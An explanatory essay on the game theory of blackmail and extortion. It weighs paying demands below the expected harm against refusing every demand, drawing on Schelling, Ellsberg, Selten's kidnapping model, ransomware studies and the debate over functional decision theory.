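# Should an agent refuse all blackmail or sometimes pay?

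## What a blackmail threat is and what the victim must decide

A blackmailer demands something and threatens harm if the victim refuses. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, use the word "blackmail" broadly. It covers a kidnapper's ransom note, a gang that locks a hospital's files and sells back the key, and a government's ultimatum, as well as a letter threatening to reveal an affair. Much of the theory comes from the work of two economists, Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, in the late 1950s. Both spent time at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force funded. They thought a lot about nuclear war, but they took many of their examples from ordinary crime.

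In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, Casselman retells one of Ellsberg's examples, which came from a New York newspaper. In December 1958, a grey-haired woman walked into a bank and gave a teller a note threatening to throw a glass of acid in his face unless he filled a bag with cash. A glass of colourless liquid stood on the ledge. The teller handed over $3,420. He had very little time and probably chose well. Whether to pay once threatened is a separate question from whether a bank should want thieves to expect its tellers to pay, and a victim can get one right and the other wrong.

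### Threats, warnings, offers and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a declaration that one will perform some act if the other party behaves a certain way, although one would plainly prefer not to perform it when the time came. In blackmail, the act also hurts the victim. Schelling gives a clear example from *Measure for Measure*. Angelo holds a prisoner he has no interest in torturing. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for her brother's life, Angelo threatens to torture him unless she submits to Angelo. He would still gain nothing from the torture itself, but the threat is now useful to him because there is someone to hear it.

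Schelling prefers to call a statement a *warning* when the speaker would want to do the thing anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would be glad to call them. If he says he will shoot, that is normally a threat, because shooting would get him into far worse trouble than the trespass did. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, says that a warning gives people information about the game they are already playing, while a threat changes the game. When Wedge tells Biggs that she will punch him if he takes the last slice of pizza, she threatens him. If Luke tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him if he takes it, Biggs learns the same fact, but Luke has not threatened him, because Luke doesn't control whether Wedge throws the punch.

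An *offer* promises something the other party would welcome if they meet a condition, such as a falafel sandwich for running an errand (Schiller's example). Someone who turns down the sandwich is no worse off than before, whereas someone who turns down a blackmailer may be. This comparison uses the person's situation before the proposal as the baseline, the outcome against which one judges whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. People dispute which baseline is right for hard bargains.

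Schelling treats a *promise* as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. Blackmail nearly always includes one, because a victim who expects the photographs to come out even after she pays has no reason to pay. The threat "pay or I publish" therefore has to come with the promise "if you pay, I won't". Schelling makes the same point about spies. To get them to reveal themselves, a government must promise immunity to those who come forward as well as threaten relentless pursuit. Such promises can be very hard to make believable. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may want to promise not to identify him, but they may find no way to make that promise binding. The simple model that follows ignores this difficulty and assumes that payment ends the matter.

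Criminal law usually defines blackmail more narrowly. The standard American example is a demand for money in exchange for silence about damaging information, even where revealing it would be lawful. A demand backed by violence tends to fall under robbery or extortion instead. American courts also have a separate notion of a "true threat", which Schiller discusses. This is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence, whether or not the speaker means to carry it out, and it need not include a demand. For the question of whether to pay, these legal boundaries matter less than the order in which the parties act and what each gains or loses from each outcome.

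### The moves and the numbers

The blackmailer moves first and either makes a threat, naming a price, or does nothing. If he threatens, the victim pays or refuses. If she refuses, he carries out the threat or lets it drop. Five quantities describe the game:

- *d*, the demand: what the blackmailer asks for, in the same units as the harm.
- *H*, the harm: what the victim loses if he carries out the threat.
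- *q*, the credibility: the probability that he carries it out if she refuses.
- *c*, the threat cost: what it costs him to make the threat, whatever she does.
- *k*, the execution cost: what it costs him to carry the threat out after a refusal.

The threat cost includes finding the secret or breaking into the network. The execution cost is mostly the extra trouble the blackmailer faces after doing real harm, such as a more determined police investigation.

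As a running example, let H = 100, q = 0.5, c = 2 and k = 20. The unit could be a thousand dollars.

| How the game ends | Victim | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, victim pays | −d | d − 2 |
| Threat, victim refuses, blackmailer carries it out | −100 | −22 |
| Threat, victim refuses, blackmailer lets it drop | 0 | −2 |

If the victim refuses, the bottom two rows are equally likely, so the victim loses qH = 50 on average. This figure is the *credibility-weighted threshold*. A victim who considers only the present case pays any demand below it.

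Ellsberg made the same comparison but held the demand fixed and asked how likely punishment must be before the victim should pay. In Casselman's worked version, the victim loses 0 if she resists and goes unpunished, 20 if she complies and 100 if she is punished. The critical probability, d/H in the symbols used here, is therefore 20/100, or one in five. She should comply if punishment is more likely than that and resist if it is less likely.

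*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent dangerous threats, gives an example in which Alice can press a button that would destroy $10,000 of Bob's money, at a cost to herself of $500. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. By Ellsberg's test, Bob should pay if he thinks the chance of her pressing it is above one in ten. But he has reason to doubt that the chance is that high, because once he has refused, pressing the button would only make Alice $500 poorer.

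### Working backwards from the last move

The usual way to solve a game like this is *backward induction*, which means working out what the player at the final move would do, then using that answer to work out the move before it.

In the running example, the blackmailer moves last. Once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat would cost him another 20 and gain him nothing, so he drops it if he cares only about the payoffs in the table. The victim can foresee this, so for her q is zero and she refuses every demand, however small. The blackmailer can foresee her refusal, so he doesn't spend the 2 it would cost to threaten her. Blackmail therefore never happens between two perfect calculators who cannot commit themselves in advance.

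A weaker test, *Nash equilibrium*, gives a different answer. On one reading in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), it requires that no player regret his own choice after seeing what the other chose. Suppose a blackmailer demands 40 and plans to carry out the threat after any refusal, and the victim plans to pay 40 but no more. The victim has no regrets because paying 40 is better than losing 100, and the blackmailer has none because he never has to carry out the threat. Yet the blackmailer would not carry it out if the victim did refuse. *Subgame perfection*, a stricter test due to the economist Reinhard Selten, rules out such plans. It requires each player's plan to remain his best one from every point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach.

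Real blackmailers do collect money, so real values of q must come from something the table leaves out. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make a threat plausible even though carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for him, or seem irrational, which Ellsberg says Hitler did without pretending. A threat can work even when the threatener has more to lose than the victim. Schelling points out that a threat to smash an old car with a new one can work if the other driver believes it.

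Selten's *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976), restated in Iqbal, Masson and Abbott's *Kidnapping model* (2017), assumes that the kidnapper may act irrationally. The kidnapper names a ransom and the family makes an offer, which may be lower. If it is, the kidnapper may kill the hostage without weighing the consequences, and the probability of this grows in proportion to the shortfall. In Selten's version, a kidnapper who does weigh the consequences never kills, because killing only adds to his losses, so all of his bargaining power comes from the chance that he will act irrationally.

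The kidnapper's best ransom demand is much lower when the family is free to offer less. Suppose the family values the hostage's life at 100 and the chance of a killing is one half if it offers nothing. Ignoring the police, Selten's formula gives a best demand of about 33, compared with the 50 that a take-it-or-leave-it demand could extract. If the kidnapper demands more than 33, the family does better to offer less than the demand and accept a small risk that the hostage is killed.

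Occasionally k is negative, meaning that the attacker gains by carrying out the threat. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) models attackers who have compromised validators, the participants who stake money to help run the Ethereum blockchain. The attacker can trigger "slashing", a penalty that destroys part of the stake, and may collect a whistleblower's reward for it. That makes the threat credible without madness or commitment, though strictly Schelling would call it a warning. If the ransom is worth more to the attacker than slashing, backward induction implies that he will demand exactly the most the victim is willing to pay. The paper acknowledges that an ordinary ransomware attacker is unlikely to know that figure accurately.

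### What to do now, and what policy to have

With q fixed at 0.5, whatever its source, we can work backwards from the victim's move. If the blackmailer demands 40, she compares a sure loss of 40 with an expected loss of 50, and pays. She would also pay 49, so a blackmailer who understands this demands 49 and clears 47 after his threat cost.

Suppose instead the blackmailer knows, before spending anything, that this victim will refuse to pay any price. A threat would cost him 12 on average (2 for certain and another 20 half the time) and earn him nothing, so he leaves her alone and she loses nothing. But if he demanded 40 anyway, refusing would still cost her 10 more on average than paying.

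The victim must decide two things. The first is what to do now that a threat has arrived, taking the threat as given. The second is what policy she wants blackmailers to expect from her, taking into account the threats that each policy attracts or deters. The answers can differ only if she faces a *responsive blackmailer*, one who predicts or learns her policy and threatens only when doing so is profitable. Against someone who sends the same demand for 40 to everybody, refusing always leaves her 10 worse off than paying, so both questions have the same answer.

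Like the blackmailer's threat, a policy of refusing all blackmail is not subgame perfect, because when the moment comes the agent would rather do something else. She can fix this with a *commitment*, which is anything that makes an agent carry out an announced policy when she would later prefer not to. Schelling's examples include trucks with a sign saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and locks, and a bank vault with a time lock that no frightened employee can open early. He also raises the idea of a law, "perhaps impractical", that would immediately confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper has nobody to bargain with. The commitment must be in place and visible before the blackmailer commits himself. Being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good, Schelling observes, if the threat is already binding, and if each side commits itself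 without the other noticing, both lose.

Whether a victim without such a device can still rationally refuse depends partly on one's theory of rational choice. An agent who follows *causal decision theory* picks the act that would cause the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The blackmailer has already made the threat, so she pays the 40. A week earlier, she would gladly have signed a binding commitment to refuse if blackmailers would hear of it and respond to it, because signing then would have prevented threats.

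*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a rival theory of the same name. An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would have the best results, including those that occur because someone predicted it. In the paper's opening case, two psychological twins in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate with the other. Twins who reason causally both defect and get $1,000 each, while twins who reason functionally both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. A functional agent acts as she would have committed herself to act, without needing the commitment, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she therefore resists extortion.

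The victim has three candidate policies. She can pay whenever the demand is below the credibility-weighted threshold, which is 50 in the running example. She can adopt *categorical refusal* and refuse every blackmail demand. Or she can adopt a graded policy, under which she is less likely to pay larger demands. For example, she might pay a demand of 5 nine times in ten and a demand of 45 one time in ten. An *acceptance function*, a(d), describes each policy by giving the probability that she pays a demand d. For the threshold payer, a(d) is 1 below 50 and 0 above it; for the categorical refuser, it is 0 everywhere; and for the graded victim, it falls as d rises.

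## The case for paying when the demand is below the expected harm

Once a threat has arrived, the threshold payer pays any demand below qH, her average loss from refusing, which is 50 in the running example.

Much of the rule's appeal comes from how strange it looks to refuse once the demand has arrived. Suppose a blackmailer wants one dollar to keep quiet about something that would end the victim's career. If she refuses on principle, she takes a real chance of ruin to save a dollar. Her refusal may discourage other blackmailers, but that is little comfort to her if she loses her job. The threshold payer also needs to know very little. She has to estimate H and q, which is hard, but she doesn't need a view on whether blackmailers study their victims or can predict their responses.

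Comparing averages assumes that losing 100 is twice as bad as losing 50. That is fine for sums she can easily afford, but if losing 100 would bankrupt her, she may sensibly pay 60 to avoid a 50% chance of it. Economists deal with this by measuring outcomes in *utility*, a scale built from a person's choices between gambles. Casselman points out that a fixed amount of money has a different utility for a rich person than for a poor one. The rule still holds if d and H are both measured in utility.

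### When payment may not end the matter

The calculation so far assumes that paying prevents the harm. If the harm still follows payment with probability r, the victim's expected loss is d + rH if she pays and qH if she refuses. She should pay only if d is below (q − r)H. With r = 0.2 in the running example, the most she should pay falls from 50 to 30. If r is at least q, paying does not reduce the risk, and she should refuse even a tiny demand.

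*Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) applies a version of this rule to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until she pays. In the paper's model, a victim who refuses is certain to lose her files, so q is 1. She pays only if the ransom is below the value of the files multiplied by the probability that the criminal returns them, which is (1 − r)H in the symbols used here. The paper cites evidence that about half of those who pay recover their data. At those odds, someone with files worth $1,000 should pay no more than $500.

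The value of r depends on what the blackmailer gains by keeping his word. Returning files takes work, since the criminal has to match payments to victims and help people whose files won't decrypt. If victims can't tell one gang from another, a gang gains nothing from honesty and does best to keep the money and return nothing. Victims who work this out stop paying. If instead a single broken promise would end all future payments, a gang in one of Cartwright and Cartwright's examples returns the files so long as it values a dollar next period at more than about two cents today. They also consider victims who check what happened to the last few people who paid. A patient gang always returns the files if victims check only the most recent case, but it can cheat now and then without much damage to its reputation if they average over a long record.

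A blackmailer may also come back for more, especially if he holds something he can copy. A victim who judges each demand separately would pay 49 for the photographs, then pay 49 again next month because he still has them and the threat is as credible as before. To apply the rule properly, she has to add the later payments she expects to make to the first one. Suppose he will ask for 5 every year, starting now, and she counts each year's money as worth 90% of the previous year's. The payments cost her 50 in present terms, which reaches her threshold even though the first demand looked trivial.

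*Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions* draws from this the odd conclusion that the criminal penalty for repeating a threat against someone who has already given in should be low. Victims who expect a second demand are less likely to pay the first, and blackmailers who foresee that have less reason to start. The article advises caution in applying the idea, however.

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a blackmailer who cannot commit to striking after a refusal or to holding off after a payment. If striking would leave him worse off, he cannot extract any money. If striking would benefit him, the result depends on how long the game can last. With a known final round, he would strike in that round even if paid, so the victim would not pay. He would then have no future payment to wait for in the round before, so he would strike in that round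 too, even if paid. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so she pays nothing and he strikes at the start. With no fixed end, however, she can keep paying him, and he holds off because he expects the next payment.

In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) apply similar reasoning to states, and mention medieval cities that bought peace with annual contributions to stronger neighbours. The weaker side is willing to pay if the present value of the tribute is below its expected loss from war and it believes that cutting the tribute would cause the war. Such a city still follows the threshold rule, but pays in instalments. A single large payment would work less well, because the neighbour could take it and attack the next day.

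### Ellsberg's critical risk

In his 1959 lecture, Ellsberg looked at the same comparison from the blackmailer's side. He used a two-by-two matrix in which the victim resists or complies and the blackmailer accepts that choice or punishes it. The victim gives in once the probability of punishment passes d/H, which Ellsberg called the *critical risk*. The blackmailer must make her believe the probability is higher than that.

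He can do this by making the threat more believable or by asking for less. A demand for 5 against a harm of 100 succeeds if the victim thinks the blackmailer has more than a one in twenty chance of striking. This helps explain why the bank teller gave in to the woman with the glass of supposed acid. The money belonged to the bank, so complying cost him almost nothing and his critical risk was close to zero.

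The teller could have reasoned that throwing the acid would gain the woman nothing and lengthen her prison sentence. The economist Tim Harford makes this point in his column *The art of blackmail* (reprinted by InvestSMART, 2013) and adds that other robbers of the time got away with much flimsier threats. One persuaded a teller that a comb in his waistband was a gun. Police later arrested the woman during a second robbery, and her glass held tap water. By the threshold rule, the teller was still right to pay, because he would lose so little of his own that even a small chance of real acid justified it.

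Blackmail over a secret is harder to make credible. Harford cites the judge Richard Posner's argument that once the blackmailer has revealed the secret, the victim has nothing to lose by going to the police, unless the secret is itself a crime. Revealing it therefore exposes the blackmailer to a prison sentence he might otherwise have avoided. This makes the execution cost k high, which gives the victim a reason to set q low.

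Ellsberg's four ways of making a threat plausible all raise q, though not by the same amount. In the running example, a blackmailer who has just met a refusal can drop the matter or spend another 20 on carrying out the threat. If he has irrevocably bound himself to carry it out, q is 1 and the victim's threshold rises from 50 to 100. A large enough forfeit has the same effect. If backing down would lose him a deposit of 25, he loses less by spending the 20. Leaving the victim unsure what would be rational for him, or seeming irrational, raises q but usually leaves it below 1. A victim who thinks there is a 30% chance that he is mad enough to carry out the threat will pay up to 30.

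Schwarz and Sonin also analyse *brinkmanship*, in which the aggressor takes a visible step that may set off the disaster. They compare it to shooting over someone's head. In the running example, the blackmailer would lose 20 by carrying out the whole threat, which makes the threat hard to believe. If he instead takes a step with a one in twenty chance of causing the full harm, he loses only 1 on average and the victim loses 5, and if nothing happens he can take another. Schwarz and Sonin prove that an aggressor with this option can extract a continuing stream of payments even when the full threat would hurt both sides. He may even extract everything the victim would give up to avoid the harm.

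### What a known threshold attracts

Raising q raises the most that the threshold payer will pay. In the running example, a blackmailer who knows that her threshold is 50 asks for 49 and nets 47. She ends up 1 better off than if she had refused, but 49 worse off than if he had never written to her.

The same thing happens at any threshold. A blackmailer who can see the victim's threshold demands just under qH and makes a profit of almost qH − c. He gains by threatening anyone for whom qH is comfortably above c, which in the running example means nearly everyone with more than 4 to lose. If he can raise q from 0.5 to 0.9, the demand he can collect rises from about 50 to about 90, so he would spend up to 40 on seeming more dangerous. He also benefits from a reputation for keeping his promises, because cutting r from 0.2 to zero raises the victim's limit from 30 to 50. A population of threshold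 payers will therefore tend to face blackmailers who are more frightening and more reliable.

This is the policy's main weakness, and it can't be seen in any single decision to pay. At each demand, the victim chooses the smaller expected loss. But both the size of the demand and the blackmailer's decision to threaten her depend on how much she would be willing to pay. Refusing a demand of 49 would cost her only 1 more on average than paying, but it would leave the blackmailer 59 worse off, because he would lose 12 on average instead of making the 47 he expected. A victim who considers only the present case ignores this effect on the blackmailer.

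### Selten's kidnapper

Victims can often haggle, and Selten's 1976 model of kidnapping gives an idea of how much that helps and shows what price a sophisticated kidnapper sets. Selten writes *a* for the chance that the kidnapper kills if the family offers nothing, which is the credibility q of the earlier examples, and *W* for the harm H. He uses *q* for the probability that the police catch the kidnapper, which is written *p* below to avoid a clash. The family's offer is *x*.

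When the family offers x against a demand of d, the chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage in anger is q(1 − x/d). Offering half the demand halves that risk, and paying in full removes it. If he keeps his temper, he takes x and releases the hostage. If the police then catch him, which happens with probability p, the family gets its money back.

Let q = 0.5, H = 900 and p = 0.1, and suppose the kidnapper demands 500. The family has a one in ten chance of recovering any ransom it pays, so paying in full leads to an average loss of 450. Offering nothing also leads to an average loss of 450, which is half of 900. Offering 250 reduces the average loss to about 394. The hostage then dies one time in four, which contributes 225. The other three times, the family pays 250, or 225 on average after possible recovery, which contributes about 169.

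The family meets a demand in full only if the last unit of ransom is worth what it costs. That unit lowers the chance of a killing by q/d. Preventing a killing saves the family H, less the ransom it will then have to pay, which costs (1 − p)d on average. The unit itself costs 1 − p. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and solving for d gives the highest demand that the family will meet in full:

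d = [q / (1 + q)] × [H / (1 − p)]

With the numbers above, this is one third of 1,000, or about 333. As a check, the last unit at that demand lowers the chance of a killing by 0.0015. Preventing the killing is worth 900 − 300 = 600, so the unit's benefit is 0.0015 × 600 = 0.9, which equals its cost.

If the kidnapper demands more than 333, the family's best offer falls. In this example, the best offer equals 500 minus half the demand, so it reaches zero at a demand of 1,000. The kidnapper can calculate this before he makes his demand.

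| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance of a killing | Ransom the kidnapper expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 180 |
| 333 | 333 | 0 | 300 |
| 500 | 250 | 25% | 169 |
| 800 | 100 | 44% | 51 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The kidnapper does best by demanding 333, the most that the family will pay without haggling. The family pays, and he releases the hostage. If the family could only accept or refuse, it would pay anything up to 500, so being able to make a lower offer saves it a third of the ransom. The kidnapper still demands as much as the family will accept, just as the blackmailer did when he asked for 49.

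The kidnapper expects to keep 300 and has a one in ten chance of prison, so kidnapping is worthwhile unless he counts capture as a loss of more than 3,000. Better policing raises the ransom but also makes kidnapping easier to deter. If p rises to 0.4, families expect to recover more of their money and will pay more, so the ransom demand goes up to 500. The kidnapper still expects to keep only 300, though, and a loss of 750 from capture is now enough to deter him. Iqbal and colleagues note that a higher chance of capture does not make families more willing to pay if it applies only to kidnappers who have killed, because families who pay for a hostage's release then have no better prospect of recovering their money.

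Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, apply Selten's game to ransomware, with destruction of the files in place of the killing. The risk of destruction that matters is the one the victim believes in, whatever the real risk is. A criminal could program the malware to destroy files at random after a low offer, although Cartwright et al. know of no case of this. They question whether allowing counter-offers is in the criminal's interest, but report that almost all genuine ransomware gives the victim some way to make one. A victim with a recent backup has an H near zero, and so almost nothing to bargain over. The basic model leaves out a criminal who takes the money and keeps the files locked, which the correction for r accounts for.

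### One-off encounters, secret payments and hidden thresholds

The argument against the threshold rule applies only if the blackmailer knows roughly what the victim will pay and acts on it. A defender of the rule can accept this argument and reply that most victims don't face such a blackmailer.

Few people meet a kidnapper or a blackmailer more than once, so a typical victim has no reputation to protect, and the blackmailer probably chose her without knowing how she would respond. In Cartwright and Cartwright's model, a criminal attacks each victim once, and she ignores the effect of her payment on later victims. Suppose that a blackmailer sends the same demand for 40 to people picked at random from a pool of a thousand. In the running example, he makes 38 from each payer and loses 12 on average from each refuser, so the scheme is profitable if more than 240 of the thousand would pay. One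 person's policy affects his decision only if the number of payers is right at that threshold. Otherwise, refusing leaves her 10 worse off on average and deters nobody.

This seems right for a single victim, but everyone else in the pool can reason the same way, and if they all do, the blackmailer writes to all of them. Cartwright and colleagues treat such spillovers between victims as a reason for governments or others to step in, since no single victim has much reason to risk the harm by refusing.

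*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 can cost more than $10,000, because it may invite other extortionists. A victim should therefore add the loss she expects from later threats to d before comparing it with (q − r)H. If paying would bring her further trouble worth 15 on average, a limit of 50 falls to 35. Paying secretly reduces this extra loss, but she cannot hide the payment from the blackmailer himself, who now knows that she pays and roughly how much. Secrecy also doesn't help much against someone who can guess her policy from her circumstances, such as a kidnapper who knows that a family wants its child back.

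The third reply, that the blackmailer cannot see the threshold, probably applies most widely. In Cartwright and Cartwright's model, the criminal knows how the value of files varies across the population but not what any particular victim would pay. In one of their examples, the share of people willing to pay falls in a straight line as the price rises. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the blackmailer has no costs. His best single price is 50. Half of his victims pay it, so he collects an average of 25 per threat, compared with almost 50 if he could see each threshold and ask for just under it. A victim with a threshold of 80 loses 30 less by paying than she would expect to lose by refusing. Victims with thresholds below 50 refuse and risk the harm. The average loss across all victims is 37.5, about a quarter less than if the blackmailer knew every threshold.

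Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the same trade-off in disputes between states. A larger demand could win the coercer a larger concession, but it also raises the risk of a war he would rather avoid. In Sechser's model, coercers ask for less when they believe the target is highly resolved. A threshold payer therefore gains by seeming tougher than she is, and loses if the coercer learns her true limit.

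A victim's threshold may not stay hidden for long. Cartwright and colleagues think it naive to assume that ransomware criminals won't move towards the most profitable demands, since those who get closer to them earn more, whether by calculation or by luck. A gang that tries different prices on many victims can learn what similar victims tend to pay, without learning any one person's limit. To stay unpredictable, victims could draw their thresholds at random, which would turn the rule into a graded policy.

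## The case for refusing every demand

An agent who refuses every demand wants blackmailers to know it, whereas one who pays demands up to some threshold does best when they can't tell how much she would pay. A blackmailer who knows that an agent always refuses leaves her alone, because threatening her could only lose him money. Her policy benefits her by preventing threats, which is easy to forget when she has just received one.

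### How much deterrence refusal needs

She can deter the blackmailer even if he isn't certain that she will refuse. If he demands 49, he gains 47 when she pays and loses 12 on average when she doesn't, so the threat is worth making only if he thinks the chance of payment is above 12/59, or about 20%. In general, that chance must exceed (c + qk)/(d + qk), which rises as the demand d falls. For a demand of 5, he would need to be more than 80% sure that she will pay.

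The victim loses an average of qH = 50 from each threat she refuses and d from each one she pays. Refusing therefore leaves her better off if it brings her fewer than d/(qH) times as many threats as paying would.

| Demand | Chance of payment the blackmailer needs | Share of threats that refusal must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 20% | 2% |
| 40 | 24% | 20% |
| 20 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 90% |

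If a victim risks an average loss of 50 by refusing a demand for 49, a policy of refusal leaves her better off if it prevents just over one threat in fifty. The closer the demand is to her expected loss, the less she gives up by refusing. Refusing a small demand is harder to justify, because she risks the same loss to save, say, only 5. But a blackmailer who asks for so little should be easier to deter, because it takes fewer refusals to make his threats unprofitable.

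### Refusing a blackmailer who predicts the answer

Yudkowsky and Soares apply functional decision theory to an extreme case of this kind, which Soares and a colleague had described in 2015. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his victim. He has written a computer program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. He can predict her perfectly, and he starts the program only if he foresees that she would pay. The program automatically sends her a letter when it starts. She receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

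The program is a commitment of the kind Ellsberg described. It makes q equal to 1, since the blackmailer has no later chance to relent, but he loses $1,000,000 if she refuses. A blackmailer without perfect foresight would still need to be more than 99.9% sure that she would pay before he started the program.

A causal decision theorist pays, because the program is already running and paying $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A follower of *evidential decision theory*, who picks the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, also pays. The blackmailer can foresee that both will pay, so they are safe to blackmail.

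The functional agent compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, her decision procedure leads her to pay when she receives such a letter. The blackmailer has foreseen this, so he sends the letter and she loses $1,000. In the other, her procedure leads her to refuse. He has foreseen that too, so he never starts the program and she loses nothing. She prefers the second world, so she refuses. If his predictions are perfect, she never receives the letter and never has to act on her decision.

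Suppose that the blackmailer wrongly takes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. Someone who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse gets it 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, an average loss of $900. The functional agent therefore still refuses, even with the letter in her hand, when she knows that he has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000.

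She switches to paying when the error rate passes 0.1%, because refusing then costs more than $1,000 on average. At 0.11%, for instance, it costs $1,100. (The paper prints this rate as 0.011%, which must be a mistake, since refusing would then cost only $110.) The break-even rate is again d/(qH), which here is 1,000/1,000,000.

So the functional agent would not refuse every demand. At an error rate of 0.09%, she would pay $800 if the blackmailer misjudged refusers just as often when asking for that amount. She refuses to pay $1,000 because refusing prevents more than 99.9% of the letters, and she would pay if it prevented only 99.8%.

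An obvious objection is that she ignores the evidence in front of her, since the letter proves that the blackmailer did threaten her. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she does respond to the letter, by using it to determine which part of her policy applies. They prefer a version of the theory that uses *policy selection*, in which an agent chooses a policy that assigns an act to everything she might observe, and then performs the act assigned to what she has observed. The victim would do roughly the same if, before going away, she had to leave her lawyer instructions for every letter that might come.

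Those instructions could be to refuse every letter, but they could also be to pay small demands and refuse large ones, or to have the lawyer toss a coin. An acceptance function is a policy in this sense. Policy selection leads to refusing every demand only if blackmailers respond so strongly to refusal that every exception would lose the agent more than it saved.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a letter that causal and functional agents both refuse to pay for. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor with a reputation for honesty writes that he knows whether the rumour is true, and that he has sent the letter only because either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. The evidential agent pays, because paying would be good news about her house. But paying has no effect on whether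 there are termites, so refusing is right here even if it deters nobody. If the chance of termites is 1%, people who would pay get the letter 99% of the time and lose $990 each on average, and their houses are no sounder than anyone else's.

### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (not the Schwarz who wrote about brinkmanship) thinks functional decision theory's advice about blackmail is insane. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections on his blog in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, which is much like the one-dollar demand in the case for paying, the victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once. "Of course you should pay!" Schwarz writes. The functional decision theorist answers that people who wouldn't pay are unlikely to receive such demands. Schwarz can't see how that is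 relevant to someone who has already received one, because she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

He also stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting his victims but not infallible, so someone who follows the functional theory could find herself in this position. The victim is certain she will never be in a similar position again, so refusing can't deter anyone else.

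A commenter on the post replied in 2022 that a functional agent might well pay the dollar. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens people regardless of whether they would pay, she pays any demand that is small enough, and the theory can be used to calculate how small. Schwarz agreed that this depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but said there could still be a blackmailer so reliable that the theory recommends refusing him and being ruined.

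Both are right, and a numerical example shows how far apart they are. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and silence costs $1, the functional agent refuses only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Against the blackmailer who errs 0.09% of the time, she would pay up to $900. It is hard to imagine a human blackmailer accurate enough for her to refuse, so in practice the functional agent would pay the dollar too. The example is probably persuasive largely because we picture an ordinary blackmailer, and nobody in this argument recommends refusing to pay one.

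The remaining disagreement of principle is about how to measure success. Suppose a million people would pay the $1,000 demand and a million would refuse, and the blackmailer mistakes 0.09% of the refusers for payers. All the payers get letters, and together they lose $1 billion. Only 900 refusers get letters, but each loses $1,000,000, for a total of $900 million. Among people who get letters, refusers each lose a thousand times as much as payers, but when everyone is counted, refusers lose 10% less.

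Schwarz accepts that, averaged over a population, selfish people who follow the functional theory often do better than selfish people who follow the causal theory. He thinks a somewhat better test is which theory gives better results in each decision problem, however the problem came about. The causal theory does better on that test, though he says he can't prove the test is the right one. Yudkowsky and Soares use the broader average because they see the decision and the blackmailer's prediction of it as two outputs of the same procedure. They think imagining a refusal while holding the blackmailer's letter fixed is like imagining that a calculator gives a different answer to the same sum.

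One defence of the functional theory, which another commenter passed on to Schwarz in 2020, holds that the person reading the letter can't assume she is real. To predict what she would do, the blackmailer considers a hypothetical version of her who has received the letter and reasons just as she does. If she refuses, she is probably the hypothetical version. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could change that. He thinks he sees the argument's point but finds no reason in it to change his view of rational choice.

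The theory also has a gap. To evaluate an act she won't choose, a functional agent has to suppose that a fixed mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, and then work out what else would be different. Schwarz objects that nobody has a good account of how to reason from a mathematical impossibility, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves leave the question open. For a blackmail victim, the question becomes how often refusers are threatened compared with payers. She might estimate this from a gang's record, but in a one-off case with a stranger she would largely be guessing, and her answer could depend on the guess.

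### Pride and vengeance

Schwarz thinks a victim can also get the benefits of refusal by having different desires, without abandoning causal decision theory. In his example, Stormy knows about an affair of Donald's. If Donald refuses to pay, the affair and the blackmail both come out, and he and Stormy both suffer. If Donald cares only about his losses, he pays, and Stormy blackmails him because she knows he will. But if he is so proud that he would rather bring her down with him than submit, refusing is the better option for him, and Stormy leaves him alone if she knows this.

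In the running example, suppose that giving in to a blackmailer feels as bad to the victim as losing 30. Paying a demand of d is then as bad for her as losing d + 30, so the most she will pay falls from 50 to 20. A blackmailer who knows this asks for 19 and still makes a profit of 17, since the threat costs him 2. Moderate pride therefore lowers the payment but doesn't stop the threats. To stop them, giving in has to feel at least as bad as losing 48, because the most he could then collect would only cover the cost of the threat.

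Pride works as a commitment, and like any other it deters only blackmailers who can see it. But the proud victim refuses a demand for 40 even from someone who sends the same letter to everybody, whereas an agent following the functional theory pays it because her refusal wouldn't have prevented anything. The proud victim hasn't made a mistake by her own standards, since refusing spares her a humiliation she cares about.

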